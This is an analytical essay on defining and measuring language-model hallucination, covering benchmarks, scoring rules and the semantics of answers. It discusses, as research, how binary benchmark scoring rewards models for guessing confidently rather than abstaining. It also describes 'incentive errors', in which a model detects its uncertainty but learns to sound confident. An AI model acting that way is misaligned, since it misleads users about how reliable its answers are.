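Huang and colleagues give the claim that Edison invented the light bulb as an example of a hallucination that comes from a popular mistake in the training data. Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, so by their definition a model that repeats this mistake has made only a factual error. They therefore say that TruthfulQA, a well-known test that contains many popular misconceptions, measures factuality, although people often treat it as a hallucination benchmark.

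The main argument for their distinction is that the two problems have different remedies, so a developer would want to know which problem a model has. A model that abstains when it is unsure will invent fewer bookshops, but abstaining won't correct an outdated answer about who hosted the last Olympics. Supplying newer documents can correct that answer.

The main difficulty is finding out what the model learned. Outside evaluators can rarely search a model's training data, and when that data includes much of the public web, some page probably supports almost any common mistake. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and also ask about things that do not exist. They generate new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot memorise the test. This is a sensible workaround, but it substitutes Wikipedia for the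 training data. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia but agrees with another page in the training data would count against the model, although under their definition it should not.

### An error that is not a hallucination

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) also separates hallucinations from ordinary errors, but without using the training data. For this benchmark, human annotators judged 17 models' answers to 827 questions in Arabic. The paper defines a hallucination as "the generation of an unsupported real-world fact" and an error as any other incorrect output.

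This reads like a narrow definition, under which C would count and B might not. Under the broader instructions given to annotators, an answer is a factual hallucination if it contradicts verified sources, which covers both B and C. Only abstentions and wrong answers that express doubt, such as "Perhaps five days, but I'm not sure," count as mere errors. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the answer expresses uncertainty, not on whether the model invented something. Alansari and Luqman also report hallucination rates for calculation questions, such as finding three consecutive whole numbers that add up to 96, where a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

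Their treatment of extra details further reduces the number of outputs counted as hallucinations. Suppose a model answers, "A fire closed the Leeds plant, and the finance director, Tom Hale, put it out." The main answer is correct, so the annotators would label it "no hallucination" and record the invented man separately as a partial hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, one false claim would make the whole output a hallucination.

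The main factual hallucination rates ranged from 25.15% for GPT-5 to 85.01% for Noon, an Arabic model. They are high partly because Alansari and Luqman chose or wrote questions that tend to mislead models. Partial hallucinations were much rarer. Alansari and Luqman report rates below 0.05% for most models, but a single answer out of 827 is 0.12%, so these figures are presumably fractions and the true rates are between 0% and about 4%.

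The table applies each definition to answers B and C:

| Definition | B (five days) | C (Tom Hale and the merger) |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Invented content only | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Hallucination (contradiction) | Hallucination (fabrication, possibly also contradiction) |
| Bang and colleagues, with the report in the prompt | Hallucination (intrinsic) | Hallucination (extrinsic) |
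| Bang and colleagues, without the report, if the training data contains the same claim | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Alansari and Luqman, following their annotation rules | Hallucination | Hallucination |

### What a narrow definition permits

Companies that sell language models have a reason to prefer a narrow definition of hallucination, because it lets them advertise a lower rate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) examined AI research tools for lawyers from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which both companies had presented as a way to prevent hallucinations.

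The companies did not agree on what "hallucination" meant. One Thomson Reuters executive, in an interview, seemed to limit it to cases, statutes and regulations that do not exist. Another, in a December 2023 press release, defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". This definition is broader, but if "completely" is taken literally, it still excludes answer B, which is right about the fire. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real legal documents.

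Their test of LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, shows how little that sense guarantees. They asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, which it correctly described as a 2010 case from the Eastern District of Virginia. But a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, though the tool's own summary suggested that a Judge Ellis had. The opinion wasn't notable either, since it was unpublished and had been cited only once outside the case's own history. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search step matched "Judge Luther" to a short court order that mentions "judge" nine times and has a plaintiff called William Luther.

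The user named a fictional judge, and the tool wrongly linked that judge to a real case from the database. This is not a hallucination under the first executive's definition, because the case exists. Magesh and colleagues count it as one because their definition covers false statements and false assertions that a source supports a statement.

Magesh and colleagues then take the narrow reading to its extreme with a hypothetical tool that answers every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. The case is real and the link works, so every citation would be "hallucination-free", even if the user had asked about tax or divorce. They call this "a plainly irrational result".

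LexisNexis could reply that its promise was only about citations, not answers. It later said much the same: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This narrow promise has some value, because courts have disciplined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. But even this promise may not hold, as Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025. The *Brown* example shows that a tool can satisfy the narrow definition perfectly and still be useless, though not that the definition is incoherent. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" as "reliable" has therefore misunderstood the promise.

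A narrow definition also leaves out the errors that take the most work to find. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the tool's claim, and may also have to check whether a later court overruled it. Magesh and colleagues think these errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to detect.

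It is hard to tell whether vendors use the ambiguity deliberately. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that when non-experts will almost certainly read technical terms in a human sense, people who keep using those terms cannot treat the effect as an accident. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why “Hallucination”?* considers whether somebody chose the word to make the technology seem mysterious, or whether salespeople found it already in use. The second explanation is more likely, since translation researchers were already using the word for a fault in 2017. The two Thomson Reuters definitions may differ only because the people who wrote them didn't consult each other.

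### Other words for it

Ji and colleagues defend "hallucination" by analogy. A psychological hallucination feels real although nothing outside the person causes it, and hallucinated text seems to rest on something real although it does not. Both are hard to tell from the real thing. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a psychological hallucination deceives the person having it, while hallucinated text deceives the reader. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites critics who object that the word suggests a system that once perceived reality and no longer does. The paper also points out that the proposed replacements carry metaphors of their own. The replacements also emphasize different aspects of the failure.

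People who prefer "fabrication" think invention is the important part. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of researchers in which 40.46% preferred this word. (It does not give the number of respondents, so the survey may have been less precise than the two decimal places suggest.) However, the word fits answer C much better than answer B, and researchers already use it in a broader sense. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the terms in use, lists one definition of "fact fabrication" as inaccurate information that is invented and absent from the training data. Another definition it lists, for plain "fabrication", covers plausible but inaccurate output from statistical prediction, which would include B. Replacing "hallucination" with "fabrication" would therefore not end the dispute about what the term covers.

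The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. In medicine, the word describes people with damaged memories who fill the gaps with false stories without intending to deceive anyone. The term has the advantage of implying neither perception nor dishonesty. It also makes missing knowledge the central feature, but Kim and colleagues object that missing knowledge explains only some errors, because a model may get a question wrong that it can answer correctly at other times. The medical sense clearly doesn't fit Answer B, because the prompt contained the report, which gave the correct length of the closure.

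In a 2024 paper, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. They restate the case in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American. They argue that ChatGPT's true statements are bullshit as well as its false ones, because it produces convincing text and never tries to represent the world.

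This makes the word unsuitable for measuring errors. Answers A to G would all be bullshit, including the correct one, and every model would have a bullshit rate of 100%. Models may also be less indifferent to truth than the argument requires. Huang and colleagues cite studies that found signals inside language models that track whether a statement is true, and cases where the output contradicted those signals. Hicks and colleagues could answer that tracking the truth is different from caring about it, and they are cautious about whether ChatGPT intends anything. Their proposal is better understood as a view about what language models do than as a label for one kind of failure.

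Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject most of this vocabulary. They argue that these systems cannot "make up" facts and do not make "mistakes", because such language hides how different the systems are from human thought. Their argument rules out "fabrication" as well as "hallucination". They later suggest "undesirable output", which refers only to what people want from the system.

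The phrase is accurate but too broad to replace a technical term. A rude reply is undesirable, and so is answer F, which abstains when the information was available. People also want different things, so a finance director who hoped to keep the fire quiet might be happy with answer C. An evaluator using the phrase would still have to specify which outputs are undesirable and for whom, and would need separate names for B and C.

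## Whether a hallucination must be stated with confidence

Answer F, "I don't know", doesn't help the user, who had supplied a report with the answer in it, but it makes no false claim about the company. Some researchers use "hallucination" only for falsehoods stated with confidence. By that definition, F is not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong answer that carries a warning, such as "A merger may have failed, but I'm not sure." Answers B and C carry no warning, so they still count as hallucinations.

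Whether the hedged answer about the merger counts as a hallucination can depend on a single word in the definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes hallucinations as "overconfident" falsehoods, which seems to exclude the answer, but OpenAI's blog post about the paper calls them "plausible but false statements", which seems to include it.

### The case for requiring confidence

In an October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues argue for the strict usage. They define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response and treat any response as confident unless it explicitly expresses doubt. Confidence in this sense depends on what the model writes, regardless of its internal state.

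Their first reason is that current models almost always write fluently, so the older requirement that a hallucination sound plausible no longer excludes anything. Their second is that a confident error is more dangerous, because it gives the reader no cue to check.

To find out how other researchers use the word, they collected 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the papers by definition:

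| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to the source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers both defined hallucination as an error of fact, confident or not, and treated it as distinct from uncertainty. Even this figure includes papers that mentioned the distinction without acting on it. The audit's sorting is also rough in places. It lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although that paper treats factual errors as a separate problem from hallucination.

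Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four of the 24 said that their own work had done so. The respondents answered before they saw the proposed taxonomy, which makes the result more credible, but 24 people is a small group. "Uncertainty" covered both the statistical estimates that researchers calculate and the doubts that a model expresses, so we can't be sure that all 23 would exclude answer F.

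### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues divide confident errors into two types by asking the model the same question in different words. If some rewording produces the right answer, they infer that the model had the knowledge and failed to use it. They call this a semantic illusion, after the psychological effect that leads many people to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. If no rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a confabulation and suspect that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it.

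In the full version of the test, each question has 30 paraphrases, none of which adds a hint. The researchers combine these with several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and with five settings for how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. A grader puts each response into one of three classes: correct, expressing uncertainty, or incorrect without any expression of uncertainty. If the response to the original prompt is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, which take account of the original prompt and all the variations:

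- **Semantic illusion:** at least one response is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no response is correct, and at least one expresses doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every response is incorrect, and none expresses doubt.

Suppose a user asks about the company's revenue without supplying the report, and the model gives answer C, about Tom Hale and the merger. The user can test what kind of error C was by asking, "What caused the third-quarter drop in revenue?" If the model mentions the fire, C was a semantic illusion. If it blames a merger or something else untrue every time it is asked, C was a confabulation.

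The labels do not always match the definition. Suppose the model first gives answer F, "I don't know", and then mentions the fire when the question is reworded. Because only the later response was correct, the formal rule makes this a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, although the model had first abstained. If the model instead confidently gives answer C, never mentions the fire, and says "I don't know" to one of the paraphrases, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which does not count as a hallucination even though the user has read a confident falsehood.

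Answer D, "Revenue fell by 15%", is true and expresses no doubt, but it does not give the cause that the user asked for. A grader with only these three classes would probably have to mark it as incorrect, so it would count as a hallucination even though it contains no false claim.

The labels also depend on how many variations the researchers try. Trying more can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not the reverse, because a correct answer still counts whatever the later answers are. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach. They found that about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with an agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

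But a single correct answer may also be luck. For the typical question among the semantic illusions, one model answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and the other only 13%. A model that named a different month each time would also eventually name the right one. The researchers checked that their paraphrases did not give the answers away, but this does not rule out lucky guesses.

### Results for fourteen methods

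Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran the methods on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which had to answer the trivia questions in TriviaQA and SimpleQA from memory.

They labelled the failed questions twice, the second time after adding a sentence that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% of the failed questions to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions hardly changed, going from 62% to 64%, so the total share of failures that counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%.

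Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. The table gives their average results, with the second labelling in brackets:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 (0.42) | 0.43 (0.42) | 0.61 (0.57) |
| Missed by the detector | 34.2% (50.4%) | 35.6% (35.9%) | 22.9% (30.8%) |
| Corrected after detection | 3.9% (2.2%) | 29.5% (30.4%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |

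The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. They conclude that the detectors mostly measure expressed doubt, and that a developer could make a detector look good by having it flag abstentions.

The paper's own labels weaken this conclusion. A question in the "expressed uncertainty" column of the second labelling never got a correct answer, so in the first labelling it must have been either a confabulation or part of the 2% that already expressed doubt. If the original answers stayed the same, as the set-up implies, at least 30 of the column's 32 percentage points were first labelled confabulations, meaning the original answers were confident falsehoods. Because the methods used only the original prompt, a detector that flagged those answers was right to do so, even though the paper counts this as a failure. The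 objection is weaker for the first labelling, but that comparison rests on only 2% of the failed questions. The methods also differed widely, so the gaps between the average scores are not very reliable.

The difference in correction is much clearer. Uncertainty-based methods corrected nearly a third of the semantic illusions they detected, but almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. One could object that the result is circular, because confabulations are by definition the errors that rewording cannot fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears among methods that don't reword anything. That answers the objection, although an error is bound to be harder to correct on a question the model gets wrong hundreds of times than on one it sometimes gets right.

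They advise developers to try rewording the question, which takes little effort, before adding a search system to fix an error. This advice does not depend on the disputed labels. In their audit, 15% of the papers passed the filters for definition and uncertainty and also concluded that a model needed new knowledge. Most of those papers had never tested a reworded question.

### Why models guess

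*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why models don't abstain more often, even though confident errors are so harmful. The explanation has two parts, which correspond to two stages of training.

The first stage is pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and the paper shows that it produces some errors even if every statement in that text is true. It compares writing a valid answer with a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. For the simpler task, half the examples are valid answers from the training text and half are errors picked at random. If the model's own probabilities are used to sort them, then

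error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*| is the number of plausible answers that are valid, |*E*| is the number that are erroneous, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at one particular threshold. Both corrections are usually small for questions like birthdays, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and standard pretraining tends to reduce δ. So a model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will write wrong ones.

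Facts with no pattern behind them are the hardest to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But the paper argues that a model doesn't have to hallucinate, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question they can't answer.

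The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to abstain. The paper argues that the usual tests discourage this because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, since guessing still improves the model's expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

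"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, *t*, into the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, it can expect to earn

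*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine. (The paper gives the cost at 75% as two points, but its formula makes it three.) Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

The paper proposes using this rule in mainstream tests of coding and reasoning, as well as in special tests for hallucination. Developers compete on the mainstream tests, so they can easily ignore a separate hallucination score. The paper shows mathematically that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it addresses how much of the guessing this scoring causes by argument rather than by training models under different scoring rules. Developers probably respond to scores that customers and rivals can see.

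### What to divide the errors by

An evaluator who counts abstentions separately has to decide how to treat them when calculating an error rate. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on difficult factual questions without documents or search tools. Its main score penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions, partly in response to the argument about guessing.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The rate therefore estimates how often a model gives an incorrect answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to answer correctly.

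Imagine two systems that each answer 100 questions. System X gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on five. System Y gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. The last row of the table shows Y after it has learned the answers to the 30 questions on which it used to abstain:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of all not right | Wrong, out of all attempted | Right minus wrong |
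|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 16% | 65 |
| Y | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 43% | 10 |
| Y, after learning 30 answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 40 |

X makes half as many errors as Y but has a higher hallucination rate by the firm's formula. Y's rate doubles when Y learns more, although it makes no new errors. The formula is useful for measuring whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer, because it excludes the questions that the model could answer. But a user who reads the rate as the chance of getting a false answer will be badly misled.

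The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* misreads the rate this way, describing it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100% and so cannot be shares of the same total. Under the firm's formula, the rate applies only to the 46 questions in every 100 that the model did not answer correctly, and 88% of 46 is about 40 wrong answers. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the score of 13 that the article also reports.

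Artificial Analysis (2025) also used "hallucinate" with a different denominator when it announced the benchmark. It wrote that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than provide a correct answer" to a difficult question, which compares wrong answers with right ones across all the questions.

The latest version of the test, introduced in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, or roughly 57%.

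Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A rate that low means that when the model failed to give a right answer, it almost never gave a wrong one instead. The rate doesn't measure how often the model was right, so a program that always abstained would score 0%.

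The rate can also fall for a good reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. The model left questions unanswered much more often, while its accuracy rose modestly.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports several measures side by side. One part of the benchmark, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all got wrong. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more of them correctly than GPT-5 did (57.0% compared with 55.7%), but o3 left only 1.9% unanswered, while GPT-5 left 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

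By subtraction, o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 31. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice for a user who is harmed by false answers, even though o3 is more accurate. The main leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining, so even a benchmark devoted to factuality rewards guessing.

A model could score 100% accuracy on attempted questions by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, which is low if either is low. GPT-5 scores 59.7 and o3 scores 57.6.

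The same results contain a real case like that of X and Y. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet about 35. Artificial Analysis's formula would give Gemini a hallucination rate of about 94% and Claude about 43%, because Claude abstained on 45.1% of the questions and Gemini on only 1.4%. Both models are out of date, but the reversal in ranking comes from the arithmetic and could happen with any pair of models.

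All these figures also depend on how a grader classifies an answer like D, since some graders group accurate answers that miss the question with abstentions.

### Avoiding falsehoods without doing the task

Liu and colleagues object to treating hallucination mainly as a problem of confidence, because rewarding abstention can reduce the number of false statements without making a model any more capable. In their example, a model is using a web page with a "Submit" button, but its internal picture of the page leaves the button out. If the model judges its own confidence well, it may say that it isn't sure how to complete the task, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted.

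A supporter of the confidence requirement could accept all of this, since the requirement only defines which outputs are hallucinations and doesn't imply that every other output is a success. An honest "I'm not sure" also lets the user take over, which may prevent a wrong payment. The objection is stronger against a developer who presents a lower hallucination rate as evidence that the model has learned more.

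Liu and colleagues give confidence some weight. They want evaluators to distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true" when extracting claims, so "A merger may have failed" would not automatically count as a false claim. They also have a separate category, incentive errors, for cases where a model may detect its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. This category fits awkwardly with their formal rule, under which any false claim makes an output a hallucination. The user sees the same false sentence about the merger whether the model is hiding its uncertainty or has a mistaken picture of the company, and usually cannot tell which.

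In the company example, a model that gave answer F instead of answer C would have a lower hallucination rate under the confidence-based definition. The user would no longer believe that a merger had failed, but would still have to read the report to learn about the fire.

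## What makes an answer responsive to a question

Answer D, "Revenue fell by 15%", gives the user no more information about the cause than answer F, "I don't know". But D looks like an answer, and it concerns the same company, quarter and fall in revenue as the question. To explain what D lacks, we need a more exact definition of addressing a question. Philosophers and linguists have developed one based on what an answer rules out.

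### Questions as sets of possible answers

In *Questions in Montague English* (1973), Hamblin describes a question as setting up "a choice-situation between a set of propositions", so answering it means choosing from that set. A proposition is roughly the content of a statement. For "Who walks?", the set contains "Mary walks", "John walks" and so on for every individual.

Hamblin's alternatives can overlap, since Mary and John may both walk. In *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) instead treat a question as a partition, which divides all the ways the world might be into cells, with each possible situation in exactly one cell. If Mary and John are the only people, "Who walks?" has four cells, each corresponding to one complete answer: nobody walks, only Mary does, only John does, or both do.

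For Groenendijk and Stokhof, a question signals a gap in the questioner's information, and an answer is an attempt to fill it. They represent this information as a set *J*, which contains every situation that the questioner has not ruled out. When the questioner accepts a statement *P*, *J* shrinks to *J* ∩ *P*, the situations in *J* in which *P* is true. We can then see which cells are still possible:

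- If only one cell is left, *P* is a complete answer.
- If *P* eliminates at least one cell but leaves several, it is a partial answer.
- If *P* eliminates no cells, it does not answer the question, even if it tells the questioner something new.

They call a statement relevant to a question if it gives at least a partial answer, and "responsive" can mean the same thing. Suppose the user knows that revenue fell and that exactly one of three things caused it: a fire, a strike or weak demand. The question of why revenue fell then has three cells, one for each cause.

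| Answer | Causes still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A (a fire closed the plant) | Fire | Complete answer |
| "It was not weak demand" | Fire, strike | Partial answer |
| D (revenue fell by 15%) | Fire, strike, weak demand | Not responsive |
| E (events reduced revenue) | Fire, strike, weak demand | Not responsive |

Answer D gives the user some information, because it rules out a fall of 5% or 30%. But any of the three causes could have produced a fall of 15%, so the user is no closer to knowing which one did.

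In the table, answer A is interpreted together with the question, as in Claimify. Taken literally, A means only that a fire closed a plant, which could be true even if a strike caused the fall in revenue.

An answer can be responsive without being true. "A strike" would be a complete but false answer to the question. Answer B is also complete, although it gets the length of the closure wrong. Groenendijk and Stokhof therefore treat truth as a separate condition. They also prefer answers that don't give more information than the question asks for, so they would rank "A fire closed the plant" above answer G, which adds that the plant is in the north of England.

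### What the user already knows

Because *J* represents the questioner's information, the same statement can answer one person's question and not another's. Suppose a user knows that a strike would have cost the company at least a quarter of its revenue, and that weak demand has never cost it more than 5%. For this user, only the fire fits a fall of 15%, so D is a complete answer.

An evaluator who sees only the question and the answer can't know any of this, and has to imagine an ordinary user instead. That usually works for a question like ours, but it is riskier for specialist questions, where an expert may get the answer from a figure that most other readers couldn't interpret.

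Some useful replies eliminate no cells. If a model replied, "The cause is the one given in the note on page 12," all three causes would still be possible, but the user could turn to page 12. Groenendijk and Stokhof call similar replies indirect answers, because such replies connect the original question to another that may be easier to answer. They left indirect answers out of their definition of relevance until somebody could formalise them properly, and admitted that leaving them out was not correct. An evaluator who applied the definition mechanically would put the reference to page 12 in the same category as answer D, though most users would much rather have the page number.

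### Why-questions

The three-way choice between fire, strike and weak demand is artificial. Hamblin set "why" aside as the one basic question word that did not seem to fit the system. "Why" is difficult for at least two reasons.

Causes can combine, which complicates judging an answer by how many possibilities it rules out. Suppose a fire, a strike and weak demand are the possible causes, and at least one of them contributed. There are then seven possible combinations. If "a fire" names one cause without excluding the others, it leaves four combinations: the fire alone, the fire with either of the other causes, and all three together. "It was not weak demand" leaves three: the fire, the strike, or both. By this count the second answer is better, although most people would find the first more helpful.

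Groenendijk and Stokhof avoid this result by comparing which cells remain, not how many. One answer is more informative than another only if it leaves some of the cells the other leaves and no others. By that test, neither of these answers is more informative than the other. This is sensible, but it means the theory cannot give every answer a score for responsiveness.

Why-questions are also difficult because nobody can list every possible cause in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes several theories of why-questions, including one by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who represents a why-question as a triple ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩. *P* is the fact to be explained, *X* is a set of alternatives that includes *P*, and *R* is the kind of explanation the context calls for. Depending on *X*, "Why did revenue fall in the third quarter?" might mean "Why did it fall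 instead of rising?" or "Why did it fall in the third quarter and not the second?" Depending on *R*, "Why did the company close the plant?" could ask for a cause, such as a fire, or a purpose, such as making the building safe.

Another philosopher, Sylvain Bromberger, tried to define the answer to a why-question more formally, building on the idea that we explain a fact by deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances. The hard part is excluding deductions that explain nothing. In one example, a taut wire 50 feet long runs from the top of a pole to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. These lengths imply that the pole is 40 feet high, but the wire isn't the reason for its height. Bromberger's definition excluded this answer, but the philosopher Paul Teller found equally unsatisfactory answers that it allowed.

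Answer D has the same fault as the wire. Anyone who learns that revenue fell by 15% can deduce that it fell, but not why. A judge model that checked only whether an answer implied the fact in question would therefore accept D.

### Ways of missing the question

An accurate non-responsive answer makes only true or faithful claims but does not answer the question. Answer D is accurate but answers a different question, "How much did revenue fall?" A reader skimming it could easily miss the difference because the two questions share a subject.

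Answer E addresses the right question but is too vague to settle any part of it. One benchmark, FACTS Grounding, is meant to detect this fault. Theorists disagree about whether such replies are answers. In an example from the *Questions* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks who was President of the United States in 1978 and is told that it was someone over three inches tall. Most theorists would not count this as an answer, but the philosopher David Braun counts it as a correct one. Vagueness also comes in degrees. "Something stopped work at one of the plants" is vague, but it is a partial answer because it rules out weak demand.

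An answer can also ignore a condition in the question. Answer A was a complete answer to the original question. If the user instead asks, "Apart from the fire, why did revenue fall?", the same answer is accurate but useless, because the user has already mentioned the fire.

Some questions have several parts. Suppose the user asks why revenue fell and whether the plant reopened before the end of the year. Three possible causes and two possibilities for the reopening make six combinations. Answer A identifies the cause but doesn't mention the reopening, so it eliminates four combinations and is a partial answer. An evaluator who checks only whether a reply addresses the question will probably pass it, but one who checks whether it fulfils the whole request will not.

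Finally, a reply can be irrelevant, such as "The company was founded in 1962." In Min and colleagues' study, the search results that PerplexityAI copied into its biographies were often irrelevant. Like answer D, an irrelevant reply leaves every cause possible, but D is at least about the fall in revenue. The partition account does not capture that difference, so an evaluator who wants to record it has to judge how close the reply is to the topic.

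### False premises and abstentions

Suppose revenue had risen in the third quarter and the model replied, "Revenue did not fall." This reply names no cause, but it is responsive because the user learns from it that there is no fall to explain. We can represent it by adding a fourth cell, "revenue did not fall", and the reply rules out the other three.

A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. Denying the presupposition gives what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a corrective answer. Most theorists do not count corrective answers as direct answers, which supply exactly the information requested. But no direct answer to a question with a false premise can be true, so a correction is the best reply. When Magesh and colleagues asked a legal research tool about a fictional judge, a responsive tool would have replied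 that no such judge existed.

An abstention such as "I don't know" eliminates none of the three causes, so by the cell test it is no more responsive than answer D. However, it doesn't look like an answer, so the user knows to look elsewhere. It can also be the right reply if the source doesn't contain the information. It therefore makes sense to count abstentions separately from accurate non-responsive answers.

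### How a true answer can convey something false

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explains how people understand more than a speaker literally says. He argues that conversation is normally cooperative and that people expect one another to follow certain maxims. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Under the maxims of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

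When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an interpretation that makes it cooperative. Grice calls what the speaker conveys in this way an implicature. In one example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and the speaker replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has not called the friend dishonest, but the listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison and may conclude that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

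Answer D can mislead a user in the same way. The user asked for a cause and expects a cooperative reply to include it if the report does. Although every claim in D is true, a user who gets only a percentage may wrongly conclude that the report does not explain the fall.

The maxim of relation can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose the report also mentions, in a section on staffing, a one-day strike in July that had no effect on revenue. The user asks why revenue fell, and the model replies, "Workers at the Leeds plant went on strike in July." This is true, and the report supports it. But the user will assume the strike is relevant and conclude that it caused the fall.

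Extra detail can mislead too. Grice notes that listeners may look for a point in extra information, so a user who reads answer G might wonder whether the plant's location in the north of England was related to the loss.

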